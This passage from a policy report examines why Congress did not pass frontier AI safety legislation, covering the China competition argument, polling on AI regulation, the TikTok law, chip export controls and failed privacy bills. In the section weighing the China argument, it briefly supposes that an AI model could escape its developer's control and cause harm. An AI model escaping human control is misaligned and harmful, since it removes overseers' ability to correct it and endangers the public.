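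Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, questioned whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would voluntarily put safety ahead of their share price. Schiff's MONITOR Act would write the administration's informal approvals into law. The executives and Trump had agreed in the accord that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

Executive action can make a law easier to write. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that Trump's June order rejected licensing but also set up a government benchmark for dangerous hacking ability. A law requiring review of AI models would need a way to decide which ones to cover, and the benchmark could supply part of it.

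The accord and the June order seem to have helped leaders who were reluctant to legislate, because those leaders could point to something the government was already doing. There is little sign that either measure satisfied the members who wanted a law. Those members kept proposing bills, and their proposals became stronger after the accord.

### Why Congress also failed under Biden

Biden had no objection to a frontier AI law. The White House promised to pursue bipartisan legislation when it announced AI companies' voluntary commitments in July 2023. When Biden signed his executive order on AI that October, he said Congress still needed to act. The next day he met the four senators running the AI forums.

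Biden's requests were vague, however. The White House did not publish a frontier AI bill for members to introduce, and the specific law Biden asked for alongside his order was on data privacy. In his March 2024 State of the Union address, he mentioned AI only briefly, and his one concrete proposal on AI was to ban its use for voice impersonation. Schumer, the majority leader, was leaving the details to the committees, so neither he nor Biden was pressing Congress to pass a particular frontier bill.

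Biden's support may also have lost Republican votes. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal his order, and Cruz opposed AI measures at the end of that year because of their link to Biden. This fits the pattern Lee found in earlier Senate votes. Biden's support did not put off every Republican, though, since Thune remained the lead sponsor of S. 3312.

Biden's order may have made Democrats less eager for a law, but this is harder to establish. They could rely on the order while Biden was in office. After Trump won the November 2024 election, they had a strong reason to put its contents into a statute before he could revoke it, but they had only about two months and did not control the House.

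Biden favored legislation, but congressional committees approved only one bill with binding duties on AI companies in 2023 and 2024. This suggests that a president's opposition was not the main obstacle. The comparison with Trump is imperfect, because control of Congress changed along with the presidency. Biden faced a Republican House, while Trump's party controlled both chambers but he did not want new rules.

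## The argument from competition with China

Opponents of new AI rules often argued that the rules would help China overtake the United States. When Speaker Mike Johnson rejected any halt to AI development on 15 September 2026, he gave as his reason that "we will lose our edge to China" (NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026)). The argument has three premises:

1. Safety duties would slow American developers.
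2. China would not slow its own developers.
3. Losing the American lead would be worse than the dangers that the duties would reduce.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. It also depends on how long a law would delay US developers relative to their lead over China, because a short delay would leave most of that lead intact.

### How much would safety duties slow American developers?

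Opponents of regulation usually cited Europe as evidence that it would hold back American AI companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House committee that Europe had "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". But European technology companies also had less venture capital and a market divided by language and national law. The rules he criticized covered the whole digital economy, so their effects are weak evidence of what audits would do to a few very large AI developers.

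California's SB 53 is more relevant evidence, because American companies kept releasing stronger models throughout the year after it took effect. But SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and a law requiring government approval before release could cause much longer delays.

The effect of a safety law on the American lead over China depends as much on the type of duty as on its strictness. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If the 45 days of government access in Mark Warner's bill delayed every release by that long, the lead in released models would fall to about four and a half months and stay there, because companies could train the next model while they waited. A rule that slowed development itself by 10% would reduce the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in five years.

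The China argument is therefore much stronger against a limit on how fast capabilities grow, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, than against the audits and reports in the FRONTIER Act. Some safety duties could even protect the US lead, such as a duty to guard the files that contain a trained model, which would make it harder for China to steal one.

### Would China keep going?

In early December 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, and American companies had stronger unreleased models. A long halt in only the United States could let China close that gap.

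Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to its public to follow national rules. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules deal largely with political content and social stability, and they exempt models not offered to the public. They add costs for Chinese developers, but they do not substitute for the duties Congress was considering for frontier AI.

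China may not be racing toward the same goal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that AI+, the country's main plan for AI, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. The plan aims to spread AI through the economy. China's government has also made no concerted effort to pool the computing power that a national AGI project would need. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the researchers behind the article, concluded that the story of a race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

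American safety duties could still carry risk, because Chinese companies could catch up without a national plan. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Chinese companies may be spending less partly because they cannot buy enough advanced chips.

The United States and China also have no agreement that both will slow down. Chinese and American researchers met at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare rules for frontier AI, but their governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement (China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*).

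### Is losing the lead worse than the risks?

If the main fear is that the Chinese government will use AI for military power or surveillance, an American lead in AI is valuable. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, took this view at a hearing in June 2025, where he said the United States was in "a new Cold War" with AI at its center, The Independent reported. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that China would use AGI to "surveil and suppress us at every turn" (Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*).

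A lead over China offers much less protection if the main fear is that developers will lose control of their own models, because an American model that escaped its developer could do as much harm as a Chinese one. In written testimony for the same hearing, Mark Beall (2025) of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the country was in two races with China and that only the race for commercial dominance was well understood. At a meeting of lawmakers and experts in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Min.

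Nobody knows how likely either outcome is, so no measurement can settle this premise. Tech Policy Press' *Who's Afraid of the PRC?* argues that American policymakers almost always treat losing to China as the greater risk. Most voters seem to disagree. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

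### Who used the argument, and for what

In the fall of 2016, at a hearing of a Senate subcommittee he chaired, Ted Cruz warned against ceding leadership in AI to China and other foreign governments, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Companies soon made the same argument about regulation. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer.

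By 2025, AI companies routinely made this argument. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry to argue for faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that other companies, including Amazon and Anthropic, also appealed to national security in their comments. It criticized this approach for turning policy choices into "binary questions of national survival".

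House Republicans cited competition with China as a reason to oppose state AI laws. At a hearing in September 2025, Darrell Issa of California, who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee, called the Chinese "duplicators". He said the United States would lose its edge unless it innovated faster than China could copy, and that conflicting state laws would prevent it from doing so (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2025). In a joint statement on 20 March 2026 supporting the White House framework, which would override state laws, House leaders said Congress had to act to "beat China in the global AI race", according to the House Judiciary Committee.

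Members also cited competition with China to support policies they had other reasons to want. In January 2026 Brett Guthrie, whose committee later received the FRONTIER Act, spoke of an "AI arms race with China" at a markup of a bill that would let the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, a Republican from the coal state of Kentucky, called for more coal power to keep up with China. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained that members kept repeating the phrase without a strategy.

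Johnson's remarks in September were unusual because he applied the argument directly to AI safety. But he was rejecting a halt to development, which the FRONTIER Act would not have imposed. The day before Johnson spoke, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had called on Congress to act immediately, citing industry figures who wanted to slow down.

### Studies of the language in Congress

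Three studies examine how members of Congress or their witnesses talk about AI and China, but none tests whether this language affected a bill.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, used an AI model to sort testimony from 28 AI hearings held in 2023 by topic (*Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers*, 2023). It found that Republicans were "far more likely" than Democrats to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats more often raised discrimination, misinformation and jobs. The announcement gives no percentages, so the size of the gap is unclear.

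*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Leach identified three widely shared ideas: that AI has enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with national values. She calls the last idea "AI nationalism" and argues that senators adopted it from industry witnesses.

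She supports this with quotations rather than counts, so the study cannot show how common the idea was. One of her examples also casts doubt on the premise that China would not slow its developers. Rijul Gupta, the head of an AI company, told senators not to copy China's rules because that kind of government control would harm the public. Witnesses could therefore cite China to argue against regulation whether they thought it regulated too little or too much.

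The third study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), counted themes in 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress posted between 2017 and 2019, before the debate on frontier AI. Competition was a common theme but not the main one. Of the tweets, 187 (13%) presented AI as an international competition, compared with 413 (28%) about ethics and 417 (28%) about innovation.

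### The TikTok law

Worry about China can also help a technology bill pass. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell its video app TikTok or lose access to the American market. The bill became law 50 days after it was introduced.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Introduction in the House as H.R. 7521 | None |
| 7 March | Markup by the Energy and Commerce Committee | 50 to 0 |
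| 13 March | House passage under suspension of the rules | 352 to 65 |
| 20 April | House passage of a revised version, as part of a foreign aid package | 360 to 58 |
| 23 April | Senate passage of the whole package | 79 to 18 |
| 24 April | Signature by President Biden | None |

Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Krishnamoorthi introduced the bill. On 13 March, House Republicans supported it by 197 to 15 and Democrats by 155 to 50, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 86*. The Senate did not vote on it as a separate bill. The House then extended the deadline for a sale from 180 days to 270 and attached the bill to an aid package for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan that Senate leaders wanted to pass.

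The 50 days followed years of preparation. Trump had tried to restrict TikTok by executive order in 2020, but the courts blocked him. Warner introduced a broader Senate bill in March 2023, but it stalled. That month the House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew (*TikTok on the Clock*, 2024). The committee's report on the House bill, *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024), lists classified briefings over the following year, including one for all House members in June 2023. The committee also held a classified hearing on the day it marked up the bill.

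The law bars app stores and web hosts from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance sells it. Under the House bill, a company that broke this rule could owe up to $5,000 for each American user, or $850 billion for all 170 million. Congress was willing to threaten technology companies with large penalties, including the American companies that run app stores.

TikTok had offered a voluntary alternative called Project Texas, under which a trusted company would store American users' data in the United States. The committee rejected it because ByteDance would still control the app's algorithm and source code in China. In 2026 Johnson was much more willing to rely on the voluntary controls of American AI companies.

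The TikTok case also shows that a divided Congress could pass a contested technology bill despite the Senate's 60-vote rule. The bill went through the same House committee that later received the FRONTIER Act, though under a different chair. In 2024 the committee acted on the TikTok bill in two days, while the FRONTIER Act went more than four months without a markup. One likely reason is that the TikTok law put most of its burden on a Chinese owner, while a frontier law would put it on American companies that many members saw as assets against China.

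The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it while he sought a deal. TikTok agreed to a sale that December.

### Chip controls and talks with China

Restricting chip exports would slow Chinese developers instead of American ones, so members who accept the China argument have a reason to support export controls. They still disagree about their effect. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while supporters of controls say chip sales help China catch up. In January 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the Trump administration of "ceding our advantages in the AI race" by allowing sales of some less advanced chips to China.

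After negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the 2025 defense bill, supporters of chip controls tried again. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require certain chips to have a way to verify their location, to make them harder to smuggle. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the new defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave chip controls out of the bill, saying they would harm the American chip industry.

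On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them to the defense bill. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act from the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. The defense bill had not passed as of 4 December, but leaders of both chambers had agreed to restrict an American AI company's sales through a must-pass bill. They had not agreed to attach any frontier safety bill to must-pass legislation.

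Other senators wanted China to accept limits too. On 23 September, Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on frontier AI with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at a summit planned for the next day. In their letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they said they wanted the talks to cover standards for developing and testing models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical ways to verify that each side was keeping its promises.

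Such an agreement would answer the objection that only American developers would slow down. It would not replace a safety law, because the US government would need power over American developers in order to comply, and a statute would be the most reliable source of that power.

### Did the argument change minds?

Congress held no floor votes on frontier safety bills, so the argument cannot have changed any. It could have persuaded a committee chair not to schedule a markup, or given a chair who already opposed a bill a respectable reason to hold it back.

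Competition with China often seems to have been a justification for policies rather than the reason for them. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, as the Republican platform had promised six months earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its powerful R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right, but it cannot have caused the repeal. Politicians and companies also drew opposite conclusions from the rivalry, usually ones that supported what they already wanted. Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people used it to "unlock" other policies.

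However, the China argument may have persuaded Trump to reject the draft safety order in May 2026, though companies had also complained about delays. Cruz had been warning about China for years before anyone proposed a frontier safety law, so he probably did not invent the concern to defeat one.

Some members who were concerned about China still proposed safety requirements. Mitt Romney called his safety bill the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their testing bill eight months after DeepSeek's R1 appeared.

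Better evidence would come from cases where one premise changed and the others did not. If members truly feared losing the lead, their support for safety duties should rise and fall with the size of that lead. They should also accept duties that would barely delay developers. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen congressional staff different credible estimates of the gap and then asking about the same bill. Memos written before a committee chair took a public position would also help. If Congress enacts the chip restrictions and they widen the American lead, members who had opposed safety duties because of China should become more willing to accept those duties.

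## Public opinion and how much voters care

Polls from 2023 to 2026 consistently found that most Americans wanted more regulation of AI. Congress may have been able to disregard these polls because few people would have changed their vote over the issue. Pollsters measure support by asking people what they want, but to measure how much people care, they have to ask them to weigh AI against other problems.

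### Why a majority can fail to get its way

Members of Congress who want to be reelected watch for issues that could lose them votes. Suppose that 200,000 of a district's 300,000 voters want an AI safety law, but only one in 200 of those supporters would change their vote over it. A member who ignores them risks 1,000 votes. If companies that oppose the law could move 2,000 votes with advertisements, on any subject, the member would be safer siding with the companies. If one supporter in 50 would switch, ignoring the same 200,000 supporters would risk 4,000 votes, and the member would be safer backing the law.

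The two sides also differ in how easily they organize. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a few people with a lot at stake organize more readily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. An AI disaster could harm anyone, but one person's letter to Congress barely changes the odds of a law, and everyone would benefit from it whether or not they wrote. The cost of audits and testing would fall on a few companies that already employ lobbyists. Olson's argument fits frontier AI imperfectly, because Anthropic wanted a federal law and wealthy donors funded groups that campaigned for one.

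*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared state laws with opinion in each state on 39 policies and found that the law matched the majority's view only about half the time. A policy's salience was one of the strongest influences on whether the two matched. Congress has further obstacles, such as the Senate's 60-vote threshold, so a popular proposal with low salience probably does no better there.

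### Support for regulation

The longest comparison over time comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research group funded mostly by the Pew Charitable Trusts. In July 2023, Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating chatbots or not far enough, and two-thirds chose "not far enough" (Pew Research Center, 2023). In August 2024, it asked all adults a similar question about AI, and about six in ten gave that answer (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*).

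Opinion probably did not change much between those surveys. Almost everyone picked a side in 2023, but 16% said they were unsure in 2024. Without those respondents, the 2024 figure rises to about 70%.

In 2025, Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In it, 80% of respondents, and 79% of Republicans, favored keeping safety and data security rules even if AI developed more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

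In 2026 Pew asked about the pace of AI instead of regulation (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked a similar question that September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked the most direct question about regulation (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

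| Date | Who ran or paid for the poll | People asked | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Pew | 3,813 adults who had heard of ChatGPT | Government will go too far or not far enough in regulating chatbots | 67% not far enough, 31% too far |
| August 2024 | Pew | 5,410 adults | The same, for AI | About 60% not far enough |
| 2025 | Gallup and SCSP | National sample of adults | Keep safety rules even if slower, or develop AI as fast as possible | 80% keep rules, 9% speed |
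| December 2025 | Navigator | National sample | More or less regulation | 60% more |
| February 2026 | Pew | 5,119 adults | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| September 2026 | AP and NORC | 2,140 adults | The same, for AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| October 2026 | Navigator | National sample | More or less regulation | 66% more, 12% less |

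These figures do not show a single trend because the polls asked different questions. Even similar questions can give different results. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll from the same month in which only half of voters said so.

The effect of wording is clearest in *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation. When asked to choose between two policies, only 21% chose a ban on more powerful systems over required safety standards, but 63% chose a temporary ban over no regulation. An advocate could cite either number as the level of support for a ban.

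Agreement also shrinks when pollsters ask who should make the rules. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) highlighted Gallup's finding that 97% of Americans want AI safety and security to be subject to rules. But only 54% in that survey wanted the government to write rules for AI companies, about as many as wanted the companies to write shared rules together. Balara (2025) reported that eight in ten voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll favored a careful approach to AI, but they disagreed about who should regulate it.

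A survey for a Harvard center found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would trust most to regulate AI, only 33% picked a new federal agency, while 48% picked independent experts, the most popular choice. Many people who wanted regulation also doubted that the government could do it well. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

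Members of Congress could therefore oppose a new regulator without clearly defying the public. Trump's accord with AI companies, for example, provided for outside auditors, the kind of overseer people said they trusted.

### How much weight voters gave AI

Gallup's monthly question is the hardest test of how much people care about an issue, because it gives them no list to choose from. Gallup, which pays for the poll itself, asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and accepts more than one answer. In July 2026, 28% of the 1,200 adults surveyed named the government or poor leadership, 12% named immigration and 11% named the cost of living (Gallup, 2026). Less than 0.5% named the advancement of computers or technology.

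Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that the share of respondents naming technology as the most important problem stayed at 1% or less in every month from March to September 2026. This figure may understate concern about AI, because Gallup has no separate category for it and might count a person who fears losing a job to AI under unemployment. The September survey began on the first of the month, so it may have missed much of the reaction to that month's warnings about AI.

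Navigator Research found much more interest when it gave people a list of issues and asked them to pick the five that the president and Congress should focus on. The share that picked AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue on the list grew as much that year. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes but still far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

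Salience tripled in ten months, while support in Navigator's polling rose only from 60% to 66%. General attitudes to AI were about as negative in 2026 as in 2023. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (full series in Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The biggest change in 2026 was the increase in how many people wanted the federal government to deal with AI soon.

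### Which dangers people had in mind

A voter who wants Congress to act on AI may be worried about jobs rather than catastrophe. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the 2026 Bentley survey, 79% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years.

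Data centers were a more local grievance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 49% opposed new data centers in their area, including 31% who strongly opposed them, while 21% were in favor. A University of Southern California survey just before the midterms found that majorities wanted more regulation of both AI and data centers (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

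People also worried about catastrophic risk when pollsters raised it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers.

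None of these questions measured how many people would vote on catastrophic risk alone. Navigator came closest by asking for people's top two concerns about AI. Safety and security came first at 44%, followed by the economy and the effects on society at 35% each. But the safety category combined scams and cyberattacks with dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so someone worried about scams but not loss of control might have picked it.

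Congress could respond to each of these concerns with a different bill. A member whose constituents complained about AI could vote for a bill on electricity costs or on chatbots for children, a subject on which parents had campaigned for years. That vote might satisfy them without imposing new duties on frontier developers.

### The warnings of September 2026

September 2026 was the best test of whether public pressure could move Congress. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and warnings from other AI company employees drew wide coverage. Ortutay and Sanders reported that some leaders of companies building frontier models then called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Voters therefore did not have to choose between the industry's account and its critics'.

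By the middle of the month, members of Congress were expressing "broader willingness to regulate AI development", according to NPR, although a quick law looked unlikely. Some House Democrats asked to delay the recess, but the House left in mid-September and the Senate followed about two weeks later. Neither chamber had voted on a frontier AI bill.

Voters' attention to AI rose late. On 16 September Everett and Gold described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut", and Navigator recorded its highest figure for AI only after the House had left Washington. A member deciding in early September whether to stay had seen little evidence that voters would punish members for leaving early.

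But lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. In 2024 the House passed the TikTok bill eight days after it was introduced, and by September 2026 it had the FRONTIER Act before it. House leaders controlled the date of the recess and evidently thought that members would gain more from campaigning at home than from voting on AI, as one would expect if few voters cared much about the issue. The leaders also opposed new AI rules, so their decision does not show what leaders who favored a bill would have done.

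It was also unclear whom voters would blame. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from 22 September, reported a significant advantage for Democrats on AI. But when an AP-NORC poll included "neither" as an option, 39% said they trusted neither party on AI, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. If most voters blame both parties or neither, Republicans lose little by blocking a bill.

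Far more people ranked inflation and the economy as priorities than AI safety, so the Democrats' victory in November does not show that voters punished Republicans over AI safety. Public pressure is also less likely to work in the weeks after an election, because some members are leaving Congress and those who stay will not face voters for at least two years.

### Laws that pass without much notice

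Congress often passes technical laws that few voters follow, so low public interest cannot be enough to stop a bill. In 2016, for example, it rewrote the main law on toxic chemicals, which dated from 1976. The House passed the final bill by 403 to 12, and the Senate passed it by voice vote. The new law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review a new chemical's safety before a company can sell it. That requirement is stricter than any in the FRONTIER Act, which would let developers release a model without approval.

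The chemical industry's main trade group supported the law, partly because it limited the rules that states could set. In 2020 Congress also ordered an 85% cut in hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers supported that measure too, and it passed as part of a year-end spending bill. In both cases, companies and leaders of both parties had agreed, so the sponsors did not need pressure from voters.

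California and New York both enacted frontier AI safety laws in the last four months of 2025, when Navigator found that only 7% of Americans put AI among their top five national priorities. Unlike Congress, both state legislatures had Democratic majorities and no 60-vote threshold, but their voters were probably not much more focused on AI than voters elsewhere.

Progress in Congress did not follow public attention either. In July 2024, more than two years before public attention surged, the Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 3312, which would have imposed binding duties on AI companies. No committee approved a comparable bill in September 2026. A sponsor could get a bill through committee if the chair was willing, even if few voters had heard of it. Public pressure mattered more in 2026, when House leaders did not want a bill, but too few voters cared enough to make refusing one politically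 risky.

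## Comparison with federal privacy bills

Data privacy is the closest precedent for frontier AI in Congress. Federal law protects some kinds of personal data, such as medical records, bank records and data about children under 13, but no federal law covers personal data in general. Congress has been trying to pass a general privacy law for more than 20 years, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act*.

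A comprehensive privacy law would apply to most businesses. People could see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them. Companies would have to limit what they collect, a duty called data minimization, and get consent before passing on sensitive information such as a person's health or exact location. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general would enforce the rules.

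Privacy and frontier AI bills go mainly to the same two committees, House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce. Cantwell, Cruz and Guthrie have had leading roles in both debates, and Google, Meta and Microsoft have a stake in both. States also legislated first on both issues. But the privacy debate long predates ChatGPT, and nobody argues that weak privacy rules could lead to human extinction. If privacy bills failed for the same reasons as AI bills, there is less need for explanations specific to AI.

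### The bill that passed committee 53 to 2

Privacy negotiators call the chairs and senior minority members of House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce the "four corners". In June 2022, three of the four agreed on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA): Frank Pallone, then chair of the House committee; Cathy McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican; and Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate committee. The fourth, Maria Cantwell, chaired the Senate committee and had her own privacy bill.

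The ADPPA was a compromise that would have overridden most state privacy laws, as Republicans and businesses wanted, and let individuals sue companies, as Democrats wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) lists five states whose comprehensive privacy laws the bill would have replaced: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia. But the bill would have preserved sixteen categories of state law, such as general consumer protection, and let California's privacy agency enforce the new federal rules.

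The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 to 2 on 20 July 2022, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup Action Sheet* (2022). Two California Democrats cast the only votes against it. It was the first comprehensive privacy bill to become available for a floor vote in either chamber, according to IAPP's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor*.

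California officials then campaigned against the bill. The California Privacy Protection Agency objected to its "sweeping preemption" in a letter to House leaders on 15 August (*H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, 2022). Ten days later, 48 public interest groups urged Speaker Nancy Pelosi to move the bill, warning that failure could "forestall progress on this issue for years to come". Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said on 1 September that the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California law (Axios, *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill*, 2022), and she never brought it to the floor.

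The bill was also blocked in the Senate. Cantwell said it had "major enforcement holes" and that Congress could not override state laws with a weak federal standard. The office of Schumer, the majority leader, told Communications Daily (2022) that he would support only a bill accepted by all four leaders of the House and Senate commerce committees. Either Pelosi or Cantwell could therefore have stopped the bill alone.

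Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House when the ADPPA failed, and Republicans did not block it. The bill might well have passed the House if Pelosi had allowed a vote. Cameron Kerry, a Brookings Institution fellow, writes in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round* (2026) that he had spoken with influential California representatives who were willing to defy her. Kerry was sympathetic to the bill, having long advocated a compromise of this kind, but the committee vote supports his account.

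### The markup canceled with two minutes to go

Republicans won the House that November, and McMorris Rodgers became chair of Energy and Commerce. On 7 April 2024 she and Cantwell released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). This time both chairs agreed, but the senior minority members, Pallone and Cruz, had not signed on. The draft again would have overridden state laws and created a right to sue.

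Cruz said that the draft as written "has no chance of passing", according to Communications Daily's *Cruz Sees 'No Chance' for Privacy Bill; Cantwell Ready to Move* (2024). He objected especially to the lawsuits it would allow. But the witnesses at a House hearing the next day all agreed that the draft was the "best chance" to get something done, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). A House subcommittee approved an updated version on 23 May.

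Some Republicans disliked a section that banned the use of personal data to discriminate. McMorris Rodgers removed it in June, along with rules on decisions made by algorithms. More than 50 civil liberties groups then asked the committee to postpone its markup and restore the protections. Her changes had lost the bill much of its support on the left, and Republican leaders were still not satisfied.

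Those leaders held a call with committee members on the evening of 26 June, according to Axios' *What's next for the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). The markup was scheduled for the next morning. Axios' *House Energy and Commerce cancels markup* (2024) reports that two minutes before the start, a staff member told those in the hearing room that the committee had canceled it. McMorris Rodgers told reporters, "This is not how the House is supposed to operate." The committee never voted on the bill, which lapsed in January 2025.

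TechTarget's *Data privacy legislation delayed as backlash grows* attributed the cancellation to the civil liberties groups, while the law firm Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* pointed to Republican opposition to the right to sue. The second account fits the timing better, because the leaders intervened the night before. Kerry adds that Speaker Johnson and Steve Scalise had reportedly warned McMorris Rodgers not to hold the markup, and that Guthrie, who later succeeded her as chair, reportedly opposed the bill too.

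### Preemption and the right to sue

The dispute over preemption in privacy bills is usually described as a choice between a federal floor, which sets a minimum that states may exceed, and a ceiling, which stops them from going further. California's privacy agency wanted a floor. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, thought even the APRA's override of state law was too narrow.

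How many state laws a federal privacy bill would override depends partly on its wording. The ADPPA and the APRA would have overridden state laws "covered by" their provisions. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood*, a 1993 railroad safety case, the Supreme Court read "covering" more narrowly than "relating to". House Republicans used the broader phrase in their 2026 bill, which would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. In *SECURE Data Act*, an analysis for IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, Zweifel-Keegan and Botero concluded that this would probably override state data broker registry laws as well as general privacy laws.

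The other dispute is over a private right of action, which lets people sue a company instead of waiting for the government to act. Suppose a company misuses the data of 10 million people and costs each of them $50. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $50, but a class action for all of them could seek $500 million. If only the FTC and the states could sue, and they were busy with other cases, the company would pay nothing.

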